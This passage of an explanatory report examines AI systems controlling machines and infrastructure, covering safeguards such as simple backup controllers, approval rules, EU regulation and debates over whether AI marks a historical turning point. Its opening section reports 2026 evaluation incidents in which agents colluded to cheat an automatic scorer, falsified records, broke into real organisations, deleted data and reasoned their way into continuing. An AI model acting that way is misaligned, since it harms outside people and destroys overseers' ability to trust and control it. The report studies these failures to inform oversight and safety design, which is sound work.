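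### Goals of its own

The most detailed evidence of AI systems taking unauthorised actions comes from incidents in 2026. These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the models' job was to attack practice targets, so they are not typical of models' behaviour in ordinary work.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined. OpenAI had assigned hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents and intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to pass by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although they recognised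 that the attack was outside their assigned task.

Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Agents also made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, trying to get past a check by the scorer that, as far as METR knows, did not exist. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

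The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers.

One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that AI systems might not side with one another. The break-in weakens that objection, because hundreds of agents cooperated without anybody telling them to. But most of the activity came from a single internal model, and the agents shared an interest in getting a passing score. The incident is much weaker evidence that systems from rival companies with different goals would cooperate.

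Anthropic's incidents each involved agents working alone. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. An assessment the company published in September describes four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
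- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of these incidents in July. The company first thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had trusted what the models wrote about their beliefs too much.

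Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had made a mistake. Anthropic still considers it reckless because it almost never questioned whether the real company was a permitted target. Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite stronger signs that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

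Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The company was judging its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. On the evidence so far, the models were trying to complete a task by unapproved means rather than seeking power.

A model that too readily assumes it is in a simulation could do real damage in a waterworks, because a command to start a pump can look the same to it whether it goes to a simulator or to a real pumping station. In a separate test by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 had internet access by design. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

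Newer models behave better but are still unreliable. In a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI system handles a million infrastructure tasks a day, and one in 100,000 cannot be finished within the rules. At a rate of 30 per cent, the system would break the rules in three of those ten tasks each day. That rate comes from a hacking exercise and is probably far too high for ordinary work, but even at 1 per cent the system would break the rules about once every ten days.

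### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

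Limited capability provides only temporary safety. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

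More access can also raise the risk even if the models don't improve. A model that is too weak to hack into a power station could still open the station's breakers if the operator connected it to the controls. Before doing that, the operator would need good evidence that the model behaves well when it is able to do harm, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence inadequate.

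## Limiting and withdrawing an AI system's access

An operator who lacks good evidence about how an AI system will behave can still use it if something other than the system limits what it can do. The physical limits of the machines it controls are the most dependable, because no command can make a motor stronger. Permissions, approval rules and laws are easier to change, and so easier to bypass.

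### Building in less

Vermeer and colleagues recommend the cybersecurity principle of *least functionality*. A machine should have only the functions its task needs, and designers should have to justify adding any others, because a hacked machine with few functions, such as a Roomba, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A robot that never handles objects doesn't need hands, and a simple floor cleaner doesn't need a processor that could run a large AI model.

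Speed limits are particularly effective because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres a second carries 120 joules (½ × 60 × 2²), but only 30 joules at half that speed. The limit works equally well whether the collision results from a mistake, a malicious user, an intruder or a misaligned goal. It has to be in the hardware, or in software that the AI system cannot rewrite, because an AI system can ignore an instruction, as Replit's agent did.

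The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, also requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. This order is easy to follow for a floor cleaner but harder for a humanoid, which customers buy because it can do jobs its designers never planned for.

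### A simple controller that can overrule the complex one

An AI system that is too complicated to verify can still steer a machine if a simpler controller can take over in time. Engineers call this the *Simplex* design. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but if a monitor detects danger, it hands control to a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces the design to a 2001 article by Sha and notes its use in aircraft and spacecraft.

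Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before it starts to brake and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. It needs 2 metres to stop, so the simple controller must take over before an obstacle is that close. At half the speed, the robot would need only 0.75 metres.

The calculation is for a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second would cover another 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop. The safe distance is then 4.25 metres, more than twice the first answer.

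*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a real rover. A neural network drove the rover along a 20-metre course of corridors. The monitor and the simple controller ran in an isolated part of the same computer, without internet access, and relied on lidar alone. As the rover approached an obstacle, they capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

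When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed. The rover swerved more, but the speed caps took effect near the walls, and it still finished the course.

The researchers had deliberately kept the safety zones at the sides small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses a similar problem in mobile robots. A complex controller can operate only where a simple one could provably recover, so an overcautious estimate of that region prevents the complex controller from using much of its capability.

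The backup also has to be a different program. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies of the same software share its design faults, so a second copy of a driving program that misreads traffic cones would probably misread them too.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as a way to limit the complex controller's authority, not to prove that controller safe. This works well when a sensor can measure the danger, as with distance, pressure or temperature. But a robot could steal a wheelchair while keeping a safe distance from everyone, so a distance limit would not prevent the theft. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that change cloud systems by placing a gate in front of each change. The gate can make a bad change less likely but cannot rule it out, because whether a deletion is a mistake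 depends on what the owner wanted.

### When stopping is dangerous

Switching to a simple controller helps only if that controller has something safe to do. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone falls if its motors stop, a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, and the robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan blocked the roads.

The European Union's machinery rules require an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A machine must not drop what it is holding, and losing its network connection must not make it dangerous. Machines must normally cut power to their motors after a stop, but the rules allow the power to stay on if the stop is monitored. A legged robot would presumably need this second kind of stop.

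Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning robot's first priority should be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to go to a safe area and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would need a place to crash without hitting people or critical infrastructure.

A fallback state that suits one machine may not suit a fleet, so designers also need to test what happens when every machine uses its fallback at once.

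### Matching authority to what people can undo

For dangers that no sensor can measure, an owner can give the AI system less authority over actions that are harder to undo. A water company might divide them like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | The AI system's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change a pump's speed within fixed limits | Yes, within minutes | Acts alone |
| Shut down a pumping station | Usually, but restarting may take hours | Acts after approval |
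| Change the dose of a treatment chemical | Not once the water has reached homes | Advises only |
| Delete the backups of control programs | No | None |

How easily staff can undo an action also depends on how often the system repeats it. Staff can quickly reclose one circuit breaker, but opening a hundred at once might start a cascade of failures across the grid. The company could let the system open one breaker an hour on its own and require approval for any more.

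The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve kinds of risk, including how reversible their actions are, how many systems they can reach and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on everything else averages only 1.17, so it would look low-risk by its average alone, even though it could do permanent damage.

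People check badly when they have too much to check, so requiring approval for everything would not be safer. Suppose an AI system issues 10,000 commands a day, one of them dangerous, and a filter sends suspicious commands to an operator. If the filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the operator sees about 100 false alarms for every real one. An operator who approves every flagged command without reading it will be right about 99 per cent of the time, but will let through every dangerous command the filter caught.

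*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further errors. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. The agencies want owners to limit such control unless a person is involved. Both warnings are sound, but asking operators to approve the AI's actions also adds to their distractions. Approval is therefore most useful for the few irreversible actions, with automatic limits on the rest.

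### Being able to switch the AI system off

An owner can withdraw an AI system's access only if the plant can run without it. CISA recommends that every process involving AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners decide in advance how poor the system's output must be before they switch.

Staff who rarely run the equipment themselves may lose the skill. The agencies suggest training them to check the AI system's output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Regular practice at running the plant without AI would also show whether the manual controls still work.

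Withdrawing an AI system can itself cause a common-cause failure. If one system runs 500 pumping stations and the company has enough trained staff to run 200, switching the system off everywhere would leave 300 stations on whatever conventional automation remains. The company would have to withdraw the system in stages, even if it had just discovered that the system was unsafe.

Staff also need to know where an AI system has access before they can withdraw it. CISA advises owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and to log an AI system's actions under a unique identity. When an AI agent uses an engineer's account, staff may find it difficult to block the agent without also blocking the engineer. Amazon's Kiro, for example, apparently used an engineer's permissions.

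The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. A system that only receives data can advise, but it has no connection for sending commands.

### One update, many robots

All these limits are less useful if an attacker can replace the software that enforces them. In their September 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single update or hack could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. A criminal might use a hijacked drone to stalk somebody, and an organised group might carry out a series of anonymous assaults. In the worst cases, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI would attack a whole country.

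In the main example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways to emergency crews. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. People trained to make the repairs might also be scarce if robots had taken their jobs.

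This attack is hypothetical, and the paper does not estimate how likely it is. RAND's team expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and thinks existing security practices could handle much of the danger if companies applied them properly.

The RAND paper recommends safe design as the foundation, then protection against tampering and hacking, and finally laws, which could include liability, mandatory standards and bans. It proposes banning armed, generally capable robots from civilian use and keeping even simple robots out of places such as military command centres. It also lists nine example policies for mobile robots. It acknowledges that these would involve trade-offs but does not analyse them in detail, so the last column suggests one difficulty for each policy.

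| RAND's example | Purpose | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AGI from robots' operating systems and use specialised AI | Prevent behaviour outside the task | Somebody must decide which models count as AGI |
| Ban AGI from writing or installing robot controllers without human authorisation and supervision | Stop it reprogramming robots | The supervisor has to understand the code |
| Ban wireless reception except from authorised sources | Prevent hijacking during work | The authorised channel becomes the target |
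| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Reduce injuries | Some work takes longer |
| Allow software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Block remote tampering | Urgent corrections wait until the robot docks |
| Require an encrypted link for human controllers | Let people steer robots away from hazards | A thief with the keys can steer them too |
| Require receivers for "keep away" signals | Protect aircraft and refineries | A forged signal could block a robot's route |
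| Require receivers for remote safe shutdown | Stop malfunctioning robots | A forged signal could stop a fleet |
| Require a beacon that announces location and status | Show that an approaching robot is harmless | A hijacked robot could send a false status |

The ban on AGI has become harder to apply since the paper appeared, because general models now lead Playground's ranking of robot models. The ban would exclude the best robot controllers available if these models counted as AGI, and would otherwise fail to cover the systems most relevant to the threat.

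If robots accepted updates only through a wired connection at their charging stations, an attacker could not reprogram them by radio while they worked. An attacker who had broken into the manufacturer could still send them a malicious update, because the charging stations would deliver it as an authorised one. Sending each update to a few robots first would give more protection against such an attack, if the malicious software's effects appeared quickly.

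The hardest conflict to resolve is between a remote stop and RAND's ban on wireless reception. The ban exempts an encrypted channel to an authorised person, so RAND's proposals do not strictly contradict one another. But anyone who steals the keys to that channel gets the same access as the authorised person.

Designers can make the theft less useful by limiting what the channel can do. Under the European Union's machinery rules, the remote supervisor of a self-driving machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. A thief could then halt the machines but could not make them ignore a person in their path. Giving each small group its own key would also limit how many machines a thief could halt with one key.

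The same rules do not allow such a machine to run while the supervisor's function is inactive. This prevents unsupervised operation, but it could also let one network failure stop every machine on a site.

### Rules for civilian machines and infrastructure

The firmest advice in the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies see established or potential uses for predictive machine learning close to the equipment, but they mostly place language models in the business network, where they can work on exported data.

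Most of the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Machines that reach the market earlier only have to meet the previous rules, from 2006. The regulation will require that a machine with self-changing behaviour stay within its "defined task and movement space", and that people can correct it at any time. A manufacturer of general-purpose robots might try to define the task very broadly, which would weaken the first requirement. The regulation excludes weapons, aircraft, most road vehicles and many household appliances, so robotaxis fall under other laws.

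According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. This gives manufacturers a reason to choose the Simplex design, since its conventional safety controller would apparently not need that assessment even if a neural network did the driving.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design them so that a person can intervene or stop them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among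 the areas whose rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

The European Union also changed which systems the duties cover. An AI system now has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the new text explicitly excludes systems that only improve efficiency or automate work. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so an AI system that schedules pumps to save electricity might still qualify if it could cut off a hospital's water.

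Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new copies of the same model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for the systems they use. A utility could therefore install an AI system in 2027 and run it for years without these duties applying, although frequent updates might eventually count as a significant change.

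EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The European Commission must add these requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half before then, new machines may have to meet only the regulation's general safety rules.

### What tight limits would cost

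The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that would not harm competitiveness. A $30,000 robot that does $200 of work a day pays for itself in five months. Halving its speed everywhere would extend that to ten months. A limit that applies only near people, like the zones around Nesti's rover, would cost much less.

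The cost of human approval depends mostly on how often a robot needs it. If each approval takes two minutes and a robot needs one every 20 minutes, one person can serve at most ten robots. Employing someone to do this for 20 hours a day at $30 an hour costs $600, or $60 per robot, which is 30 per cent of the value of the robot's work. If only irreversible actions need approval and each robot takes one every two hours, one person can serve up to 60 robots, and the cost falls to $10 per robot, or 5 per cent.

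Limits can also cause deaths if they keep out a machine that is safer than the person it would replace. If Waymo's figures are right, banning robotaxis until they made no mistakes would increase the number of serious crashes, because people would drive instead.

Strict rules in one country might also shift production to other countries. RAND's team fears that Chinese companies could come to dominate the robot market, giving China a way to spy on or sabotage their customers. A US restriction that weakened American manufacturers could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Bans are also hard to enforce, because a company can follow a ban's wording while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not examine millions of robots.

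These costs are a strong argument against banning general-purpose robots or requiring approval for every action. They are a much weaker argument against a separate safety controller, limited permissions or regular practice at manual operation, because these measures leave most of a machine's usefulness intact. Nesti and colleagues did find, however, that separating the two controllers made their rover considerably more complicated to build and test. Vermeer and colleagues argue for starting now, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before the robots are in use. Humanoid sales are still in the tens of thousands a year, so manufacturers can add a safety controller to nearly all the humanoids they will ever sell without recalling any.

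## Arguments that this would be a turning point in history

A *turning point* is a change that lastingly alters the course of history. Several writers expect AI to cause one, especially if it controls machines and infrastructure, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity", but it is hard to tell what would prove him right or wrong.

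### Growth, permanence and influence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines *transformative AI* as AI that leads to a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thinks AI would probably qualify if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs, or the jobs that earn most of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. AI-based surveillance or weapons might also qualify, and so might AI scientists that invented a decisive technology. The AI scientists would not need to control any machines, because people could build what they invented.

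Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give more weight to whether anyone could undo the change. They call a change *practically irreversible* if no group could reverse it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the effects are.

| Level | What changes for good | Past example |
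|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of life, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important areas of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Wealth, health and other measures of human progress, by an extreme amount | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think wider use of existing AI could be enough to reach their lowest level of transformative change, for example if swarms of armed drones changed war as much as nuclear weapons did.

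A third definition concerns how much people can influence the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) interprets this as a claim about how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort now instead of at another time. Influence in this sense depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential, even though they lived at a pivotal time.

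MacAskill doubts that the present is the hinge of history, but he considers fast growth the best argument that it might be. If the world economy grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's must therefore be brief, and people living through it are more likely to see the inventions that determine what comes later. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition is ambiguous in important ways and criticises his arguments against the idea that the present is the hinge.

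An event can meet one of the three definitions without meeting the others. Nuclear weapons changed war permanently without causing an industrial revolution. If AI were bound to end up running everything, its arrival would be a turning point but not an influential time, because nobody could affect the outcome. Permanent change is closest to what "turning point" ordinarily means, so fast growth matters mainly because it might have permanent effects.

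### Amodei's rite of passage

Some people who argue that AI would be a turning point in history also sell the technology. On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay in which he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" for humanity. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

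Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that works unaided for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing in about 2027. It could control existing machines through a computer, though it would have no body of its own, and he suggests that it could take over self-driving cars. He thinks it could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer.

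Amodei has a financial interest in this claim. By his own account, Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year, and investors will pay more for a company whose product might change history. He also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he includes AI companies among the dangers and supports heavier taxation of the rich. He and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

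His interest is a good reason to be wary of his timetable, which depends partly on things he sees inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot check. Anyone can examine his arguments, so his interest is a weaker reason to dismiss them.

### Production without workers

There are at least four arguments that AI control of machines would be a turning point. One way to test them is to ask whether the conclusion would still follow if an equally intelligent AI system had no access to machines or digital infrastructure.

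The economic argument is:

1. The number of workers limits how much an economy can produce.
2. A general AI system that controlled enough robots could do all the work, including making more robots.
3. Factories can add robots much faster than a population can add workers.
4. Therefore, output could grow faster than ever before, and production would no longer depend on people.

The first premise is sound for today's economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that for more than a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour. The estimates of doubling times support the third premise, provided robots can do nearly all the work.

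The second premise depends on AI that does not yet exist. The best robot models still cannot reliably do most of the tasks that Playground tests, and running a whole economy would take many skills that such tests leave out.

The word "all" in that premise matters because people can move to other work as long as machines take over only some of it. Amodei illustrates this with farming. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and very few do now, but most of their descendants found other work.

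Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it would also be good at the jobs displaced workers move to. He adds that developers usually find the gaps in a model's abilities and fix them with further training, often within months. That is a reasonable description of software skills, but fixing a gap in physical work, such as a robot hand's poor sense of touch, may also require new hardware.

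The argument for a turning point depends on the AI system having access to machines and digital infrastructure. A system that only told workers what to do might raise physical output a good deal, but people would still have to do the work. The system would also need considerable intelligence, since factories full of industrial robots still need workers.

Even very fast growth would be a turning point only if its effects lasted. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses how military dominance might make them last. A country with twice its rival's output might have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for such dominance. But an economy can double by building more of the same factories, which would give it more weapons without making them 30 years more advanced.

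### Power without cooperation

Kulveit and colleagues make a political argument that does not require a plot by anyone, human or machine:

1. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI systems, and the machines they control, could provide all of these instead.
3. Governments and companies that relied on AI would outcompete those that kept relying on people.
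4. Therefore, even well-meaning governments and companies would come under pressure to stop relying on people, and would then have less reason to look after them.

Some historical evidence supports the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and that investment in education helped turn both into democracies within about two generations. They contrast these countries with the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. Because it does not depend on taxing its citizens, it can give them less say and use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

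*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, uses the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given many citizens a comfortable life but little say in government. The comparison is better evidence that people might lose influence than that they would become poor. Oil wealth does not always reduce citizens' influence, however. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its workers.

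*Position* proposes taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax could pay for help for people who lose their jobs. But it would also make the government more dependent on income from AI, which is the danger at issue, so it would matter a great deal whether citizens had a secure legal right to a share of that income.

Some parts of this argument depend on access more than others. AI that replaced office workers could move much of a country's tax base from wages to company profits without controlling any robots. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would still need police officers and soldiers if those citizens rebelled, and some officers and soldiers might refuse to act. Armed machines could replace them, as the argument about AI-enabled coups also assumes. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would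 control them. These machines might not need to be especially intelligent, since keeping a crowd out of a square is easier than drafting a tax law.

Existing AI only partly supports the second premise. Maven has reduced the number of staff needed for targeting, but not for most of an army's other work. Competition is already encouraging some delegation. Waymo, for instance, reduced how often its cars request human confirmation as its fleet grew. It is much less certain that competition would push governments to delegate decisions about their own citizens.

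The loss of influence would also have to be permanent to count as a turning point. Sienicki and Sienicki require that people lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to get it back. They add that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. People who can still vote, and whose votes still change what the government does, have a way to regain influence.

### Machines that decide and act

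The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, that AI is an agent rather than a tool. People decided what a printing press would print or which cities an atom bomb would destroy, he says, while AI can make such decisions itself. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records him telling an audience at Davos in January that AI is like a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

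His argument can be put like this:

1. Until now, people have decided how to use every technology.
2. AI systems can make these decisions themselves.
3. An AI system with access can carry out its decisions without a person in between.
4. Therefore, people would no longer be the only ones whose decisions shape history.

The first premise is too strong, because a landmine explodes without anyone deciding that it should at that moment, and the Phalanx gun can shoot at missiles by itself. Still, a general AI system can choose actions that its designers never considered, unlike a landmine, which can only explode. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for the second and third premises as they apply to computers, because nobody had assigned the attack to the agents that joined it. No general AI system has yet done anything comparable with a large number of physical machines.

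Harari argues that access matters more than intelligence. A top American tax lawyer would be helpless in the savannah, he says, but is more powerful than all the lions in the world inside the legal system. Similarly, an AI system doesn't have to build an army if a bank or government has already given it a position of power. He worries more about "AI bureaucrats" that decide who gets a loan or which building to bomb than about rebellious robots. When he gave the interview, he thought AI was extremely intelligent only in narrow fields. General models have since become much more capable, which makes it easier to give one system many such positions.

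Harari also asks whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, which could let them own property, run companies and sue. They would gain this access through law, without needing to control machines. He compares inviting AI into society to Vortigern, a king in fifth-century Britain, hiring Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and then losing the country to them. The comparison assumes that AI systems would want power for themselves, and there was little sign of that in the 2026 incidents.

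The conclusion also covers decisions too small to matter much. Waymo's cars constantly decide when to cross a junction, and this has not changed the course of history. To mark a turning point, machine decisions would have to affect something important, such as who holds power, and people would have to be unable to correct them.

### Choices that become permanent

The fourth argument is about dependence:

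1. Once an essential service relies on an AI system, people gradually lose the ability to run it without one.
2. Organisations have to choose the systems, and governments the rules, before anyone knows how well they will work.
3. Therefore, an early choice could last long after people had come to regret it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare AI control of machines and digital infrastructure to electricity, which nobody could now abolish without a catastrophic loss of life. Harari accepts that companies could "pull the plug" on one malfunctioning AI system, but doubts that they could do so with the systems running every hospital, school and army at once.

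People may also lose skills before machines can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if workers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach them. Suppose a water company has enough trained staff to run all 500 of its pumping stations by hand, but loses a tenth of those staff each year and trains nobody new. After seven years, it can run only about 239 stations by hand (500 × 0.9⁷).

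However, a society can depend on a technology without being stuck with a particular choice. Cities have depended on electricity for more than a century, and in that time many have replaced their power stations, changed the owners of the grid and rewritten the safety rules. A society that could not manage without AI might still be able to change its AI supplier. Particular choices do sometimes last, as with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is still in use although many people think other layouts are better. Being stuck with an AI system that controlled its own updates, or with an owner too powerful to replace, would be much more serious.

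MacAskill calls the extreme version the Value Lock-In view. On this view, a future technology will let those in control at the time impose their values on the rest of history. He associates it with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have in mind AI far more intelligent than humans, which nobody has built.

Modern hospitals already depend on software that has hardly any intelligence. General AI would broaden this kind of dependence, because one system could run many services, and it might make the system's decisions harder to check. But people can still withdraw AI from some services. When Waymo stopped its robotaxi trips on freeways, people could still drive themselves. Withdrawing robotaxis would be harder in a city where few people had a car or knew how to drive.

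### Intelligence and access compared

The table compares three cases: a highly capable AI system that can only advise people, narrow automation that controls machines, and a highly capable system that controls machines and digital infrastructure.

| What might change | Capable system without access | Narrow automation with access | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on workers | Workers produce more but still do the physical work | Machines take over some jobs, and people move to others | Machines could do nearly all the work |
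| Need for cooperation | Rulers need fewer advisers, but people must still carry out orders | Rulers need fewer people for specific tasks, such as guarding a border | Rulers could replace most of the people who might refuse |
| Who decides and acts | The system has to persuade people to act | Machines act alone in situations that designers planned for | Machines could act alone in situations nobody planned for |
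| How easily people can go back | They can ignore the advice while they still have the skills | They may already be unable to run the service by hand | They might be unable to run many services at once |

Narrow automation with access has the longest record. Industrial robots, automatic grid protection and self-steering missiles have been in use for decades. They have changed factories and warfare, but they have not made workers or soldiers unnecessary. They have made some services very hard to run by hand, so the argument from dependence is the only one that needs no further progress in AI. A turning point confined to warfare might not need general AI either, if Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are right about drone swarms.

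A capable system without access to machines or digital infrastructure could still bring about a turning point through science. If the AI scientists Karnofsky describes designed a new source of energy and people built it, history could change course without the AI controlling any machines. For those who already expect this, machine control would not be the cause of the change but could make it faster and harder to reverse. A system without access might also gain it later, which is part of Amodei's reply to people who are reassured that AI has no body.

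A system with both broad abilities and real authority would strengthen all four arguments, but so far such systems exist mainly in software, where general models can already run computers and cloud services by themselves. In the physical world, general models have steered a few robots through tests and demonstrations. The arguments that machines could replace nearly all workers, or nearly everyone who might refuse an order, depend on such systems becoming cheap, reliable and widespread.

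## Arguments against calling it a turning point

Some critics of the turning-point claim deny that control of machines would change the world so much, either because people would stay in charge of the AI or because software has run machines for decades. Others accept that the change could be enormous, but expect it to take decades, to lack an identifiable turning point, or to begin in software and research before AI controls many machines. Objections about timing and cause are less reassuring than objections about size, because the change could still be enormous.

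### People decide how much power AI gets

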